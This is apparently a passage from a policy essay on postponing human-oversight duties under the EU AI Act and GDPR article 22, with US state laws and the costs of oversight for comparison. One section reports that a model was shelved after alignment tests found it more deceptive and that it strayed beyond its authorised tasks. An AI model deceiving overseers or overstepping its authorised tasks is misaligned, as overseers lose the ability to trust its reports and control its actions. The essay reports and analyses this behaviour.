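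In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary school students who spent six weeks in after-school sessions with an AI tutor improved their English by about 0.23 standard deviations. A benefits agency that automates approvals can pay families sooner. Across a continent, a year of such gains could outweigh the errors that an overseer would have caught.

These examples are better evidence for using AI than for postponing oversight. In the Swedish trial, the software helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, but at least one always did. In Nigeria, teachers guided the sessions, and a tutoring program is generally not high-risk under the AI Act, unlike software that grades exams or decides admissions. The case for speed is strongest when a tool works well and only paperwork or a missing standard is holding up its provider. It is weak for a tool like Samagra Vedika, the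 software because of which Bismillah Bee lost her food card, since faster deployment would spread its errors sooner.

### Whose rights wait

In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, nine rights groups jointly object that lawmakers reopened the Act before its main safeguards had started to apply, on weak evidence and without a proper impact assessment. They fear that powerful companies will now treat the time between a law's adoption and its application as a second chance to weaken it. Soares reports that, by campaigners' count, 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with NGOs. These figures measure access to the Commission, not the merit of the arguments made there. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry was also dissatisfied because it found the EU's deregulation too slow.

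Data protection authorities objected more mildly. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, made up of national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor generally supported simplification but were concerned about postponing the core rules for high-risk AI. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed the Commission's plan to end registration for systems that providers themselves judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must enter, so outsiders have less information for checking whether an exemption is justified.

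People do not lose all protection in the meantime. What they have instead depends on how a decision is made.

| Person affected | Safeguard postponed | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | A competent overseer, and notice that the employer uses the system | Equality law, and GDPR article 22 if software alone rejected the application |
| Benefit claimant | An impact assessment before a public body first uses the system | The GDPR, administrative law and appeals to a court |
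| Borrower | An impact assessment of the credit-scoring software | The SCHUFA ruling on decisive scores, and the right to an explanation |
| Person matched by face recognition | Confirmation by two people, unless the law exempts the use | Data protection law, and limits on live identification by police |
| Student accused of cheating by exam software | Software that staff can interpret and override | Data protection law and the school's own appeals |

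The postponement matters most to people whose cases are decided by officials using a machine's advice. Article 22 of the GDPR gives little protection to these people, including the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The postponed duties were meant for the officials who check such cases. A family in the same position in 2027 could still go to court, but usually only after its benefits had stopped.

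The amendment also affects factory workers, because it moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and into machinery law. By August 2028 the Commission must add requirements there that reflect the Act's design rules, including the rule on human oversight. But it does not have to carry over article 26, which requires deployers to assign human oversight to trained people with authority. Workplace safety law may fill part of the gap. AlgorithmWatch and the other groups doubt that rules written for physical safety will cover software that sets the pace of work or monitors staff.

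### The proposal to change article 22

The Commission has also proposed changing article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill that is still under negotiation. The bill would rewrite the article's prohibition on solely automated decisions as a list of conditions under which organisations may use them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

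This second change could be decisive for the bank whose software rejects 1,900 of 2,000 applicants, because it would largely remove the objection that the bank could have hired more recruiters. Applicants would then have to rely on asking for a person to reconsider. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. Supporters answer that companies need to know when automation is lawful. That is a fair aim, but lawmakers could clarify the exception without widening it.

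Member states removed the change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that governments had agreed their negotiating position on the whole bill. The Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the position as "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). If governments kept that deletion, the change can return only through Parliament or in the final negotiations.

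Parliament is further behind. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. *Digital Omnibus*, from the employers' group Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. Article 22 therefore still applies as before, and probably will for much of 2027.

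Other parts of the bill could weaken oversight without changing article 22. The Commission would let organisations refuse or charge for personal data requests they consider abusive. According to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (netzpolitik, 2026), a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the bill would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used such requests to defend their rights as workers, and without the data behind a decision they would have little evidence to give a human reviewer.

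### The United States: one order and three state laws

The American federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump called for a light national framework and argued that 50 sets of state rules would hold companies back. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

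The order singled out a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. As passed, the law gave people who were refused a job, a loan or housing the right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Before the order, Colorado had postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The state thus hesitated over much the same duties as the EU did, and for similar reasons.

Laws on the largest AI developers have fared better. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The law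 firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The audits are the most promising part, because outsiders would check whether a company follows its own framework. However, these laws are mainly about catastrophes. California's covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. None of the three gives a person refused a benefit a right to human review, and an auditor could find a developer compliant even if a welfare office misused the developer's model. The laws are also cheap to obey for the few companies they cover, which may explain why they survived when a broader law like Colorado's ran into difficulties.

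### When a company holds back a model

Companies sometimes delay deployment themselves. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October 2026, after internal alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Reuters on 28 September, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Both faults undermine human oversight, because an overseer who approves an agent's task relies on the agent to stick to it and report honestly.

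The decision shows that a company can give up a release for the sake of control, even to its own disadvantage, but not that companies will do so whenever they should. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and it had no obligation to publish a less flattering outcome. A company that waits also risks losing customers to a rival that does not.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a way around this problem. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Unlike the red lines that Volker Türk wants, these limits would move. The proposal suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable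 and is easy to game, but he offered to collaborate.

An agreement on limits would remove some of the competitive pressure, which no company can do alone. Outsiders would need to verify it, and competitors who did not write it might reasonably suspect that the limits favor those who did. It would also not change ordinary uses of AI. For example, a bank's recruiters may be unable to question a ranking of applicants made by a model far below any such limit.

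### How much does oversight slow deployment?

Lawmakers postponed the EU's oversight duties without measuring how much time they would take. The preamble cites consultations and a burden "heavier than expected", but gives no figure for human oversight. The promised saving of 5 billion euros covers the whole package, not oversight in particular.

The most specific estimate comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which put the cost of meeting the requirements at 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, or about 4 per cent. Verifying compliance could cost another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. Deployers would spend roughly 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on the time human oversight takes.

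If those figures are right, oversight costs too little to delay many useful systems. But if a reviewer costs 50,000 euros a year, 8,000 euros pays for less than two months of their work. That might be enough for a small firm that hires twice a year, but not for a benefits agency that decides 10,000 cases a day, where even 20 reviewers would cost a million euros a year. The estimate therefore probably understates the cost of effective oversight where it matters most. It also measures cost rather than delay, and the cost would delay deployment only if a company could not pay reviewers or could not hire them.

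There is better evidence that regulation in general can reduce the supply of software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) estimates that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps in Google's store off the market and halved the number of new ones. This large effect is a reason to take complaints about compliance seriously. But the estimate covers the whole regulation, whose rules on consent and data handling affect far more apps than article 22 does.

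OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but it did not say by how much. GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month, so customers waited at most about two months longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had planned. This was one company's choice about one model, and a hospital or welfare office that has to train staff and rewrite procedures might need much longer.

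Whether postponing oversight is justified depends largely on how long deployment would otherwise be delayed. The screening programme discussed earlier finds 140 more cancers a year with AI. If good oversight would add another 20 a year, but preparing it takes three months, the programme forgoes 35 detections and makes them up in less than two years. If preparation takes two years, the programme forgoes 280 detections and needs 14 years to make them up, by which time it will have replaced the software. A regulator who knew only that oversight "slows deployment" could not distinguish these cases. Staged approval, as in Utah's acne pilot, avoids much of this trade-off because patients benefit while physicians are still checking.

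The postponement could provide the missing evidence on whether oversight duties slow deployment. If they do, European agencies and employers should adopt high-risk AI noticeably faster before December 2027 than after it, even allowing for the rush to qualify for the exemption. Testing this would require a count of the systems adopted. The EU's public database could have supplied one, but the rules that define which systems belong in it do not apply until the same day as the oversight duties.
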